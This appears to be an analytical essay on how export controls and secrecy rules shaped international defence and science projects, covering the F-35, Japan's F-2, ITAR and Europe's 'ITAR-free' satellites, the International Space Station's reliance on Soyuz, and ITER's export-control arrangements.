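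The United States could do serious harm to another country's F-35 fleet without a kill switch. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, an American research group, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without American maintenance, parts and networks would "quickly be hobbled". They could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down if their software were not updated.

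In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning to break the maker's lock and install other software. He gave no details, and Trevithick thinks he may have been speaking figuratively. A government that did this would still have to replace American support for mission planning, and the United States would probably cut off its spare parts if it had not already done so. Even with the source code, the government would still need those parts. Tuinman still favoured the aircraft. He said that an F-35 without further updates would be better than other fighters, which helps explain why governments accept the terms.

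### Japan's F-2 and the GCAP fighter

Japan had already tried to write software that the United States withheld. In the late 1980s the two countries agreed to develop the F-2, a fighter based on the American F-16. Some members of Congress feared that the project would help Japan build a rival aircraft industry, and the United States withheld the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer. The F-16 is deliberately unstable, which makes it agile, and it cannot fly without constant corrections from that computer. Japanese engineers therefore had to write their own flight-control program, drawing on work with an earlier research aircraft.

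The F-2 first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000, later than planned and at a much higher cost. The extra software work caused only part of the delay and extra cost. Japan had also chosen a larger composite wing, which cracked in tests, and a new radar of its own design. By duplicating the software work, Japan gained flight-control software that its own engineers understood and could change.

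One of the Japanese defence ministry's requirements for the F-2's successor was the freedom to modify it. Japan first turned to Lockheed for help, but in December 2022 it joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to have a fighter in service by 2035. Britain and Italy had helped pay for the F-35, and Japan had bought it. At a conference in May 2025, speakers from all three countries said that each would keep the means and the right to develop its own version of the new aircraft. Hunt reports that the countries intend to place no restrictions on one another's access to systems and software.

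The partners have yet to show that they can keep this promise. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained in 2025 that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with the other two. If they do share everything, each government will have to trust the others to protect the full code. Any country that then makes its own version will have to test it separately and keep it compatible with its partners' aircraft.

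## Satellites under arms-export rules and Europe's ITAR-free designs

Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software because the United States withheld the American code. European satellite makers, by contrast, could buy parts from American firms, which sold them willingly. But from 1999 the United States controlled where satellites containing those parts could be sent, and one European manufacturer began to sell satellites that it said had no ITAR-controlled parts.

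### A failed launch and the advice that followed

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed while carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American firm Loral. Insurers of the next satellite due to fly on that type of rocket worried about the rocket's reliability. An independent review committee, made up largely of engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, agreed to examine China's explanation of the accident.

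According to *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, by the U.S. House Select Committee under Christopher Cox, the review committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing. The Chinese engineers showed the reviewers design details of the unit that senses the rocket's motion. The reviewers thought that China's explanation of the failure did not fit the data radioed back during the flight. They pointed to two other possible faults, recommended more tests, and sent a preliminary report to the Chinese launch company in May 1996, all without a licence to give this advice.

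According to the U.S. House Select Committee, American officials who later assessed the damage thought that the review may have helped China find the real cause of the failure sooner, and that the advice could make its rockets more reliable. They worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, since the same methods would help with ballistic missiles. Most of their conclusions were tentative, but the Pentagon thought it very likely that the review had led China to the fault.

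In a July 1999 reply posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999), China argued that a launch need not expose a satellite's secrets. It said the launch company needs only a simplified mechanical model of the satellite to calculate how satellite and rocket will vibrate together, and that nobody can reconstruct the satellite from this model. That may be right, but the American complaint about Intelsat 708 concerned advice on the rocket.

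### Satellites return to the Munitions List

The State Department traditionally controlled satellite exports under ITAR. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Congress passed a law reversing this in 1998, while the House committee was still investigating, and the satellites and all related equipment returned to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999. Research satellites had stayed under ITAR throughout, which affected joint science missions.

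The engineers who advised China had broken an existing rule: helping a foreign country with a rocket was a defence service and needed a State Department licence, whichever department controlled the satellite. Congress chose to supervise the whole satellite trade more closely, rather than demand better enforcement of that rule and leave control of satellites unchanged. Under ITAR, a Pentagon monitor had to attend technical meetings with foreigners at the American company's expense, though NATO countries and other close allies could be exempt. Congress also had to be notified of contracts worth $50 million or more, or $100 million for those allies.

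### How one part brings in the whole satellite

A single American component put an entire foreign satellite under ITAR, according to *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study by a research institute that works for the Pentagon. A French manufacturer that used one controlled American chip would have needed American permission to send its satellite to a foreign launch site or customer. Because American rules barred almost all satellite hardware from China, using the chip would also have ruled out launching on a Chinese rocket.

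Chao (2009), in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao*, told a congressional subcommittee that once the law had made the satellite a munition, every part of it counted as a munition too, whether sensitive or not, including a simple bolt. People involved in drafting the law had told his study group that they did not intend this.

American suppliers needed approvals for marketing, contract talks, shipping, insurance and the investigation of failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which a firm needed before beginning technical discussions, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. One supplier told Van Atta and colleagues that an Australian on a European customer's team had to leave the discussion during a meeting. If a foreign part came to the United States for repair, the American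 firm needed another licence to send it back.

### The Spacebus 4000

Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, offered a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite that supposedly had no parts on the Munitions List. Customers could therefore launch it from China, and the company also sold such satellites to China. Chinese launches were attractive partly because they were cheaper. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite without American parts that the European operator Eutelsat had booked on a Chinese Long March rocket. China's bid was as much as 40 per cent below those of its Western competitors.

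An "ITAR-free" satellite could still contain American components sold under the Commerce Department's rules, as long as the manufacturer's suppliers had classified them correctly. Thales relied on its suppliers' assurances that they had.

For other components it needed substitutes. Nobody can repair a communications satellite in its distant orbit, so once engineers find a European chip that does the same job, they must show that it will withstand the vibration of launch and then years of radiation and extreme temperatures. They must also test it with the equipment around it. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the example of the SED-26 star tracker, which uses the stars to determine which way a satellite is pointing. After the European Space Agency (ESA) spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, engineers redesigned the tracker without American components and used French ones to detect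 and correct errors.

American companies said in the same survey that ESA had directed European firms to look for suppliers outside the United States and had funded competing products to avoid ITAR, build up European industry, or both. Some said the European Union also supported the strategy. The companies were describing their competitors' funding and gave no totals, so their answers are not enough to determine how much of the money was a response to ITAR. European governments were already investing directly in commercial satellite manufacturing and would probably have backed some European-made components even without ITAR.

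### Parts that were not free after all

The State Department spent several years investigating whether the "ITAR-free" satellites were in fact free of ITAR-controlled parts. The Washington Free Beacon's *French defense contractor flouting export rules* reports that a department official wrote to Thales's chairman, accusing the company of refusing to cooperate for two years and demanding design information. Evertiq's *U.S. may deny Thales export licenses*, citing Reuters, adds that the department threatened to refuse licences to the company's American suppliers. Although Thales had tried to keep these satellites outside American export controls, it still depended on American parts for other products.

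On 9 August 2013 Thales conceded that American suppliers had been misclassifying ITAR-controlled parts as commercial since about 2000, in a statement that the trade newspaper SpaceNews printed in full. The State Department attributed any violations to those suppliers and cleared Thales, which had already stopped selling the ITAR-free line.

The U.S. State Department's *State Department Concludes Settlement of Export Violations* (2013) announced a settlement the same day with one of the suppliers, Aeroflex, a New York maker of radiation-resistant electronics that faced 158 alleged violations. SpaceNews reports that between 2001 and 2003 Aeroflex shipped to France 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000, and that these were later launched from China. Aeroflex agreed to a fine of $8 million, half of it suspended to reflect what the company had spent on fixing the problems. It had disclosed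 nearly all the violations itself.

The State Department said that the chips had harmed national security by giving China a more reliable satellite capability. But it was hard to tell which of the two lists an item belonged on. Aeroflex had followed Commerce Department guidance, although only the State Department could decide whether an item fell under ITAR. The legal test was whether a part was specifically designed for space, and its use on a satellite did not prove that it was. The Export Law Blog accepts the case against the customised chips but doubts that the State Department had shown that most of the other parts met this test.

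Thales had long said that the State Department was adding ordinary components to the list to block sales to China, and ESA officials had said much the same. Thales's change of position is weak evidence against that complaint, because the department could still refuse licences to Thales's suppliers.

### Did ITAR cost American firms their market?

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) made the boldest claim, stating in *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated* that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 to 27 per cent after the 1998 law. It also estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). In the AIA's own survey, 90 per cent of respondents linked export controls to the industry's decline, but SpaceNews notes that only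 20 companies answered.

Two studies for the government found a smaller fall, and its size depended on what they counted.

| Measure of American share | Before the change | Transition | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellite manufacturing (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% (1996–98) | 52% (1999–2001) | 42% (2002–06) |
| All commercial communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 84% (1994–98) | 79% (1999–2001) | 65% (2002–06) |
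| Geosynchronous communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 72% (1994–98) | 66% (1999–2001) | 62% (2002–06) |
| Geosynchronous satellites, main contractors (Van Atta and colleagues) | 68% (1995–99) | – | 58% (2000–06) |

Geosynchronous satellites, which orbit once a day, give the fairest comparison. In the late 1990s American firms built large fleets of low-orbit satellites for a few telephone networks, which temporarily raised their share of the total. Without those fleets, the American share fell by about ten percentage points. Even this figure is based on few launches. The American share by revenue was 37 per cent in 2005 and 75 per cent in 2006, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which year is chosen.

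The Air Force Research Laboratory also worked with the Commerce Department, which sent a compulsory survey to 274 space companies and business units early in 2007. The 202 that replied reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue, but roughly a sixth of the companies' actual foreign sales. The government refused only about 1 per cent of licence applications, and the firms mainly blamed the wait for licences. Complying with the rules cost the largest contractors around 1 per cent of their foreign sales, and the smallest suppliers nearly 8 per cent.

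The companies estimated these losses themselves, and a firm that loses a contract cannot always know why. Many American firms also had little at stake. In a later and larger survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, only 26 per cent of respondents used the export-control system for space products.

*Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*, a 2008 study that Chao co-chaired for CSIS, a Washington research group, also concluded that the industry was losing market share and that small suppliers were suffering most. It used the same survey data, so it does not independently confirm the laboratory's findings.

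Van Atta and colleagues built a database of satellites launched from 1995 to 2006, with 1,271 subcontracts, and looked at whether customers had changed suppliers after 1999. Telesat of Canada bought 15 American satellites before switching to the European firm Astrium for its last three, and told an American company that export controls were the reason. It was the only major customer they found that had permanently left. Arabsat, an Arab operator, said ITAR was why it did not buy American satellites, but it had not bought any before ITAR applied either.

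They found "little quantitative evidence" that the controls had hurt the main American contractors, and several other causes fit the timing. The world market turned down in 1999, just as the rule changed. Operators already had too much capacity, and they needed fewer new satellites because each could do far more than an old one. Two European manufacturers had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the transfer. European public investment helped them, and some buyers preferred a supplier from their own region.

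Exchange rates may also have contributed, though neither study measured their effect on satellite sales. The euro was weak in its first few years, which made European satellites cheaper, but it recovered strongly after 2002. The weak euro therefore explains the early losses better than the later ones.

Van Atta and colleagues did not dismiss the industry's complaints. Licensing delays had worsened only recently, and might not yet have affected launches of satellites ordered years before. On this evidence, American firms probably lost some contracts because of ITAR, especially for parts, but it was not the main reason for their falling share. Neither study comes close to supporting the drop to 27 per cent that AIA cited.

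### Why a restriction can create competitors

ITAR could encourage European engineers to develop their own parts even if it shifted few sales at first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that licences and delays for an American chip cost a European manufacturer $2 million per satellite, while developing a substitute would cost $20 million. The substitute pays for itself after ten satellites. If it also lets a customer save $20 million by launching from China, the saving on one satellite covers the development cost. A government grant would make the investment easier to justify.

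Chao told Congress that the controls may have encouraged at least one country that had been happy to use American components to develop its own space technology. Van Atta and colleagues also thought it likely that the controls had spurred foreign governments to build up their own industries. Before 1999, a European firm had to offer a better or cheaper part than its American competitors, but afterwards it could win an order with an equivalent one because the customer would avoid American licensing.

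This effect depends on having engineers who can make the substitute and enough customers to pay for it. Thales still needed Aeroflex's custom chips for a satellite it sold as ITAR-free. Chao accepted that the controls may have slowed other countries' space programmes or made them more expensive. Delaying China's programme may have been worth some lost American sales. But China could buy satellites from Europe, which made the restriction less effective while American suppliers still lost business.

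### The reform of 2013–2014

On 2 January 2013 President Barack Obama signed a law that ended the requirement to keep every satellite under ITAR. The State and Commerce Departments published the new rules in May 2014. The rules moved less sensitive satellites and parts to the EAR, according to a law firm's summary, *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*. In October 2024 the Commerce Department also dropped its licence requirement for some spacecraft exports to Australia, Britain and Canada.

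The reform did little for anyone who wanted a Chinese launch. The Commerce rules let a foreign satellite bound for most countries contain a limited share of controlled American parts without an American licence. For China the permitted share of these space parts is zero, so a single part can still keep a satellite off a Chinese rocket.

Thales had dropped its ITAR-free line by August 2013, before the new rules came out, so the reform cannot have caused this. The State Department's investigation is a more likely cause. The reform made American parts easier for other customers to choose, but European firms had already paid to develop some of the alternatives. A manufacturer whose French star tracker has passed its tests would have to pay for new tests if it went back to an American model.

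## The International Space Station and joint science missions

European satellite makers avoided American export rules by designing satellites without American parts. The governments that built the International Space Station used American parts but divided the work so that no partner needed to know much about the inside of another's modules. This division helped less on science missions, where engineers from several countries may work on a single instrument. It also did not reduce American reliance on Russian spacecraft, which became awkward once Congress had banned most station payments to Russia.

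### Modules and the joints between them

NASA, the American civilian space agency, runs the station with Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Space Agency. Each partner built its own part of the station. Europe supplied the Columbus laboratory, Japan another laboratory, Canada a robotic arm, and Russia several modules, including Zvezda, which the station cannot operate without. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016) explains that the builders needed to know only how the pieces would connect, physically and for power, communications and environmental control. European engineers could finish Columbus without drawings of the equipment in the neighboring American module.

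By the end of the 1960s, NASA had adopted the principle that partners in a joint project would exchange neither money nor technical expertise. The National Academies' *U.S.-European Collaboration in Space Science* (1998) describes the United States in those early years as generous towards its partners but careful to avoid unnecessary technology transfer. When Russia joined the station programme in 1993, NASA worried about the security of its technology and again kept technical exchange to a minimum.

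Secrecy was only one reason for the design. Separate modules also let each partner use its own factories and skills and gave each something to be proud of at home. The partners might well have divided the station in much the same way without ITAR.

The partners still had to share some information, and Article 19 of the agreement their governments signed in 1998 sets the terms. Each partner must transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary for the work, and must handle requests quickly. But no partner has to break its own laws to do so, so ITAR still applies. The supplying agency marks any data that is export-controlled, commercially confidential or classified. The receiving agency and its contractors may use marked data only for that agency's work on the station, unless the supplier agrees otherwise in writing.

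### Permission to talk

Before an American contractor's engineers can discuss controlled hardware with foreign colleagues, the contractor usually needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract with the foreign parties that sets out what the Americans may explain, to whom and for what purpose. The State Department must approve the agreement. If a conversation moves beyond what it covers, the Americans have to stop until the department approves an amendment.

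The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built with the European and Canadian space agencies, needed at least 200 of these agreements. A smaller project with Japan, a satellite that measures rain and snow, needed 20 to 30. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, each agreement could take up to six months to process. These waits could overlap, so they cannot be added together to get the total delay.

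Staff on the Webb telescope and two other missions described cases in which NASA staff knew how to solve a foreign partner's hardware problem, but export rules and licensing delays kept them from sharing the solution. Project managers also had to ask partners to leave meetings, so some began to schedule separate NASA-only sessions.

Thirteen foreign space agencies told the inspector general that American export rules were a challenge, and one called ITAR "the largest inhibitor of technical exchange". Six of the seven NASA project managers he interviewed said the rules harmed their projects. The complaint is credible because people on both sides of the restriction made it, but the report does not record how many days the projects lost.

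### A failed instrument

The most serious documented harm involved Astro-E2, a Japanese-American X-ray astronomy satellite. About three weeks after its launch on 10 July 2005, a fault in its liquid-helium cooling system disabled its main instrument.

Managers recognised during the project that export law might obstruct the exchange of information, but they did not work with NASA's export specialists during planning to decide which data the two sides would need to share. When the engineers needed the data, there was too little time left to get approval, and staff were unsure what they could say. The people fitting the instrument into the spacecraft therefore lacked information about how the parts worked together. One contributing factor listed in NASA's accident report was the failure to carry out a data-transfer plan, mainly because people had misunderstood what ITAR allowed.

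The accident report therefore does not show that ITAR forbade an exchange that would have saved the instrument. If the managers had planned better, the engineers might have had the data in time under the same rules. But without the rules, they would not have needed a plan or legal advice to talk to each other. The case also shows that when a project is divided at its interfaces, engineers who know only their own side may miss a fault that arises when the two sides work together.

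### How far the rules reached, and how far people thought they did

Misunderstandings of this kind were common enough for NASA to ask the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to hold a workshop on them. One purpose was to distinguish problems caused by the rules from problems caused by misreading them. More than 60 people attended in September 2007, including scientists, university export officers and State Department regulators. Finarelli and Alexander (2008) summarised the discussion, which was not meant to produce agreed findings.

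A 2002 exemption let American universities do fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, with many foreign colleagues without a licence. It covered only accredited institutions of higher education, but a space mission normally also involves companies and government laboratories. It was also unclear whether results had to be published already or whether an intention to publish was enough. Because some violations are crimes, institutions tended to choose the stricter reading and, according to Finarelli and Alexander, often took on burdens that might not have been necessary.

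In one case from before the exemption, university researchers were afraid to travel abroad to help a foreign university build an instrument for a major NASA-funded mission. COGR's *Examples of University Problems* (2001), a handout from an association of American research universities, used the case to argue for looser rules. On NASA's SOFIA project, a telescope carried in an aircraft, a German official gave the Americans a technical document. The Americans did not realise they could return it without a licence, and went through the lengthy process of getting one.

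Delays caused by caution still result from the restriction, since nobody would be cautious without it. But training and clearer guidance can reduce these delays without releasing anything sensitive. Japan's space agency teaches its staff a basic course on ITAR, the American arms-export rules, every few months. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, gives each international mission team one person to answer questions about ITAR, which its officials say has improved project management.

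### What the dates show

The measured delays are for licensing as a whole, not for individual missions. The survey of the space industry found that the average wait for a technical assistance agreement roughly doubled between 2003 and 2006. GAO measured how long the State Department took to refer a case to other offices for review, which rose from 7 days in fiscal year 2003 to 20 in the first seven months of fiscal 2007. It blamed inefficient procedures, staffing problems and a troublesome electronic system. So part of the wait came from how the department ran the process rather than from closer study of the risks.

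The Mid-Infrared Instrument (MIRI) on the Webb telescope offers a rough test of how much the rules slowed foreign partners. JPL and a European consortium built it in a 50/50 partnership. According to *System engineering and management in a large and diverse multinational consortium* (Wright, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2008), twenty-one institutes in ten European countries built the optical system, while JPL supplied the cooler, the software and the detectors. The cooler and the optics have to fit together closely, so the partners probably had to discuss this boundary more than they would a hatch between two station modules.

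The UK Space Agency's *Mission Review* (2025) reports that MIRI's team was nevertheless the first of the four Webb instrument teams to deliver, and credits the consortium's British management. An American university led one of the three later teams. Export control evidently did not stop a European-led team from delivering first, even on a project with 200 technical assistance agreements. However, MIRI might have been ready sooner under looser rules, and four instruments are too few for a proper comparison.

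Other delays on joint missions had little to do with secrecy. The State Department must approve most of NASA's agreements with foreign agencies, to ensure the government uses its treaty powers properly. It is supposed to complete its initial review in 20 days. Of 82 agreements approved between 2012 and 2014, it met that deadline for four, and yearly average review times ranged from 87 to 132 days. Only one of the department's legal officers handled NASA's agreements. Foreign partners may not know or care which office is responsible for a delay, so complaints about "American rules" can easily mix delays caused by secrecy with those caused by slow approvals.

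A long wait for an agreement did not always delay a mission. The department took 148 days over the agreement for Hayabusa 2, a Japanese mission to collect pieces of an asteroid, and the two agencies signed it about two weeks before launch. They had kept planning under a temporary agreement, and Japanese officials said the delay caused no significant problems. By contrast, a technical problem with a French instrument delayed the launch of InSight, an American Mars lander, from 2016 to 2018. The delay was that long because a mission that misses its chance to leave for Mars may have to wait two years for another.

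An official at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center estimated that most of Webb's technical assistance agreements would have been unnecessary under the export reforms that followed the satellite dispute. But the telescope benefited less than its managers had hoped. It stayed under ITAR because some of the technology in its main mirror has potential military uses.

### Paying Russia for a lifeboat

The United States invited Russia into the station programme partly to stop it from selling missile technology. Russia agreed to follow international limits on such sales, and the United States agreed to pay it $400 million for its work on the station. By 1998 NASA had paid about $800 million. Meanwhile, reports accumulated that Russian organisations were helping Iran build ballistic missiles.

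Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which both houses passed unanimously and President Bill Clinton signed on 14 March 2000. Section 6 banned American government payments to the Russian space agency, or any other part of the Russian government, in connection with the station. The president could lift the ban by formally finding that Russia opposed the spread of such weapons to Iran, that it was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers, and that its space agency and the bodies under it had made no such transfers for at least a year. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) lists narrow exceptions, including one for imminent danger to the crew. Congress later added Syria and North Korea to the law, which became known as the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA).

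The ban mattered because the station's crew needed a way to escape in an emergency. Russia's Soyuz capsule could stay docked for months, while the American space shuttle could not. NASA had planned its own rescue vehicle, but the Bush administration cancelled it as the station's costs grew. Under a 1996 agreement, Russia had to provide 11 Soyuz spacecraft for the station, and the last of them was due to return to Earth in April 2006. After that Russia wanted payment, and without payment American astronauts could have stayed aboard only while a shuttle was docked.

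After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the administration planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010. The last shuttle flew in 2011, after which the Soyuz was the only way for people to reach the station, as the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) notes.

Congress therefore made exceptions to its own law:

| Date of exception | Payments allowed until | What made it necessary |
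|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2005 | 1 January 2012 | The last Soyuz that Russia owed was already at the station |
| 30 September 2008 | 1 July 2016 | A Soyuz took three years to build, so NASA had to order in 2008 for flights in 2012 |
| January 2013 | End of 2020 | American companies were not yet ready to carry crews |

The timing of the 2008 exception shows how little choice Congress had. Russia sent troops into Georgia in August, which cast doubt on congressional support for the exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008). Congress still passed it the following month as part of a large spending bill.

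By July 2019 NASA had bought 70 Soyuz seats for $3.9 billion. The seats cost an average of $55.4 million each, with prices ranging from about $21.3 million to $86 million, according to the inspector general's figures as quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. NASA had no other supplier for most of this period, which must have weakened its position in negotiations, although inflation and Russia's own costs may explain part of the price range. NASA spent nearly five times as much on these seats as it had paid Russia before the ban.

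### Whether the ban changed anything

Supporters of the law argued that it gave the Russian space agency a financial reason to oppose illicit exports. There is some evidence for this. The State Department said the agency's former head, Yuri Koptev, had introduced significant security controls at many of its organisations. Russia also revised its lists of controlled goods, set up an export-control commission in 2001, and in 2002 gave its regulators power to enforce the rules. But the American official who described these national reforms credited cooperation between the two governments, and did not attribute them to the law.

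The CIA reported that in 2003 Russian organisations were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran, and that enforcement in Russia was lax. A later American intelligence report found much the same for 2006. Neither Clinton nor President George W. Bush made the finding that would have lifted the ban, probably because neither could have defended such a finding. Squassoni and Smith observe that Iran's Shahab-3 missile advanced more slowly than analysts had predicted in 1998, but the predictions may simply have been too pessimistic. The law also had little influence over the Russian defence and atomic energy ministries, which did not depend on NASA's money and which critics also accused of helping Iran.

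The ban does not seem to have delayed any crew flight. Congress made the first exception five months before the last Soyuz under the old agreement was due home, and the second in time for NASA to place its order. From 1999 to 2005, however, the ban prevented most station purchases from Russia, and NASA had to return to Congress whenever an exception was about to expire. The law may have influenced Koptev's agency somewhat in its first few years. After 2005 it mostly created paperwork, because Congress could not credibly threaten to stop buying the only seats available.

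SpaceX, an American company, began carrying astronauts to the station in 2020, which changed the relationship more than the law had. Two years later NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to exchange seats without payment, with Americans flying on the Soyuz and Russians on SpaceX's capsule. Each side still needs the other, because mixed crews ensure that people who can run the Russian and American segments remain aboard if either spacecraft is grounded. The exchange has continued during the war in Ukraine. Chris Williams, an American astronaut, went up on a Soyuz in November 2025 for a stay that ran into 2026.

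The modular design had protected each partner's know-how, but it did not provide NASA with a spacecraft. Even if Russia had shared every drawing of the Soyuz, NASA would still have needed a factory and several years to build one. Squassoni and Smith mention a proposal to buy the designs and know-how and build the capsule in the United States. They thought this and several other options were unlikely, for reasons such as politics, cost and time.

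### Keeping China out

Since 2011, Congress has used NASA's annual spending law to bar the agency from cooperating "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless the project passes a special certification process. In 2016 NASA had one active agreement with China. The two countries had exchanged data on subjects such as lunar science and Himalayan glaciers, and most of what NASA provided was already public.

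An American and a Chinese scientist can compare published measurements of a glacier without an ITAR licence, but the spending law can stop NASA from taking part even if neither scientist knows anything sensitive. Its sponsors cited China's human rights record as well as the security of American technology, so the law is partly a sanction and cannot be judged only by how many secrets it protects.

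NASA's counterintelligence staff ranked China among the top cyber threats to the United States and warned that closer cooperation would require stronger controls. The ban reduces the number of Chinese officials and engineers who have a legitimate reason to attend NASA meetings, but it does not protect against hackers. It also makes a capable partner harder to recruit. The National Research Council argued in 2014 that the ban substantially reduced the international resources available for a human mission to Mars.

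NASA faced a similar threat to its technology when it admitted Russia to the station, and managed it by keeping the modules separate and exchanging little technical information. It now uses the same method with India on NISAR, a joint radar satellite. Each country built its own radar, and India also supplied the spacecraft. A station module or an instrument from China could in principle connect to American equipment on similar terms. The United States would still have to decide whether to depend on Chinese equipment for years, as it depended on Russia's Soyuz.

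## ITER and the limits of the secrecy explanation

American law keeps NASA from cooperating with China, but the US Department of Energy has been working on a fusion reactor with China and Russia since 2007. The reactor, ITER, is under construction in southern France, and its other members are the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. ITER has access restrictions and is many years late, but the evidence suggests that the restrictions caused little of the delay.

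### Why a fusion experiment has secrets

ITER will heat two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, until their nuclei fuse and release energy. The fuel will be hotter than 150 million degrees, so magnets must hold it away from the walls. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, as a step towards fusion power stations.

ITER is a civilian project, but its technology also has military uses. *Export Control* (Maas, 2013), a presentation by ITER's contact person on the subject, gives this as the reason for the controls. Hydrogen bombs use the same fusion reaction as ITER, and a little tritium makes an ordinary atomic bomb more powerful. The reaction also releases fast neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium. Measurements of how these neutrons behave can help weapon designers check their calculations. Beryllium, which ITER's designers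 first chose for the reactor's inner wall, can reflect neutrons back into the core of a bomb. The superconducting magnets could be used in compact ship motors, and the devices that heat the fuel with high-frequency waves could be used in microwave weapons.

Several ITER members already have nuclear weapons, and they would learn little about making a bomb from the project's documents. The greater concern is probably that knowledge from the project might spread beyond the members or help one of them with other military technology.

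### Mostly Commerce Department rules

ITAR, which caused so much trouble on the Webb telescope, plays little part in American work on ITER. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012), a notice to firms and universities from the laboratory that manages the American share, explains that jurisdiction lies mainly with the Commerce Department. The American project office had asked Commerce to classify several items, including, in an inquiry dated 17 October 2007, the system that recovers unburnt fuel from the reactor's exhaust. Commerce replied two days later that both the equipment and the technology were EAR99, the lowest category in the EAR, for items not on the department's control list. The ruling replaced earlier ones, so officials may already have known the system well.

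According to Hollis and Maynard, American work for ITER generally falls under EAR99, but Los Alamos held a licence for the exhaust system in addition to its two licences for controlled tritium technology. The exhaust system licence was probably needed because of who would receive the technology. The Oak Ridge notice warned that some members' technical representatives were affiliated with institutions of concern to Commerce, and that sending them even low-category technology could require permission.

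Other American agencies control narrower areas. The Energy Department's rules on foreign nuclear assistance exclude fusion reactors as such, but they cover techniques for separating deuterium from ordinary hydrogen on a large scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of tritium itself.

Published design information needs no licence, but production know-how and improvements to the design may. For example, a published drawing might show the shape of a tritium vessel, while the method of welding it gas-tight could be controlled. A presidential directive also allows scientists to publish fundamental research openly if the agency funding the work records that it qualifies. Hollis and Maynard found that ITER, in its own reviews, had also let many research projects publish without restriction.

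Each of the three Los Alamos licences lasted about ten years and covered the ITER Organization, all its member nations and their technical representatives. Within the terms of the licence, American engineers could therefore discuss controlled tritium technology with Chinese and Russian colleagues without applying again for each exchange. The Webb telescope, by contrast, needed many separate agreements, even though its foreign partners were close allies.

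### Article 20 and seven sets of export law

The members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the text. The agreement contains two commitments that can conflict. Under Article 10, the members support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of the knowledge they generate for the project, and must treat one another equally. Under Article 20, they may use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes and may not pass it to anyone who would use it for weapons. Under the same article, no member has to transfer anything "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations".

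If the two commitments conflict, national export law prevails, as it does on the space station, so a member may withhold a drawing needed for the reactor. The other members can ask for consultations or mediation by the chair of the ITER Council, ITER's governing body, but they cannot force the member to hand it over.

Members' control lists differ, so one member might restrict a part that another exports freely. In June 2008 the council set up a working group on export control, chaired by Michael Roberts of the US Energy Department, according to the ITER Organization's *The challenge of export control*. The group brought together about twenty people from the members' governments, ITER agencies and export-control authorities. Maas checked the reactor's parts against the different lists to find out which were controlled. He explained in the organisation's *Anything to declare?* that he did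 not want an item "blocked by customs on its way to the ITER site". By October 2010 the organisation and the members' agencies had drafted lists of possibly controlled items, which the organisation was about to reconcile, according to its *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*.

The group could warn members of problems but could not decide licence applications for them. For many purchases, the ITER Organization also had to issue an end-user certificate, a statement of who would receive an item and for what use. Maas reported in December 2013 that the organization had issued 20 certificates and had received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. The paperwork therefore seems to have been manageable six years after the agreement took effect, but these figures do not measure how long anyone waited for a licence.

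During its two decades of operation, ITER may also create technology that needs controlling. The council can propose such technology for international control lists, but only by unanimous vote, so any member could block the proposal. Each government could still restrict exports of the technology under its own law.

### Who owns the know-how, and who can read the documents

Other restrictions at ITER protect commercial secrets. A firm that spent years learning to make a component does not want to teach its methods to competitors in six other economies. The agreement therefore has separate rules for background knowledge and knowledge generated for ITER. It also treats unpublished know-how and trade secrets separately from other background knowledge, such as patents.

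| Knowledge built into a component | Use at ITER | Publicly funded fusion research by other members | Commercial fusion by other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated for ITER | Free licence | Free licence | The owner must offer a licence |
| Background patents and similar rights | Free licence | Free licence | The owner must try to supply the component or license the knowledge |
| Background know-how and trade secrets | Free licence to the ITER Organization, in confidence | The owner must try to sell a licence or the component | The owner must try to supply the component or license the knowledge |

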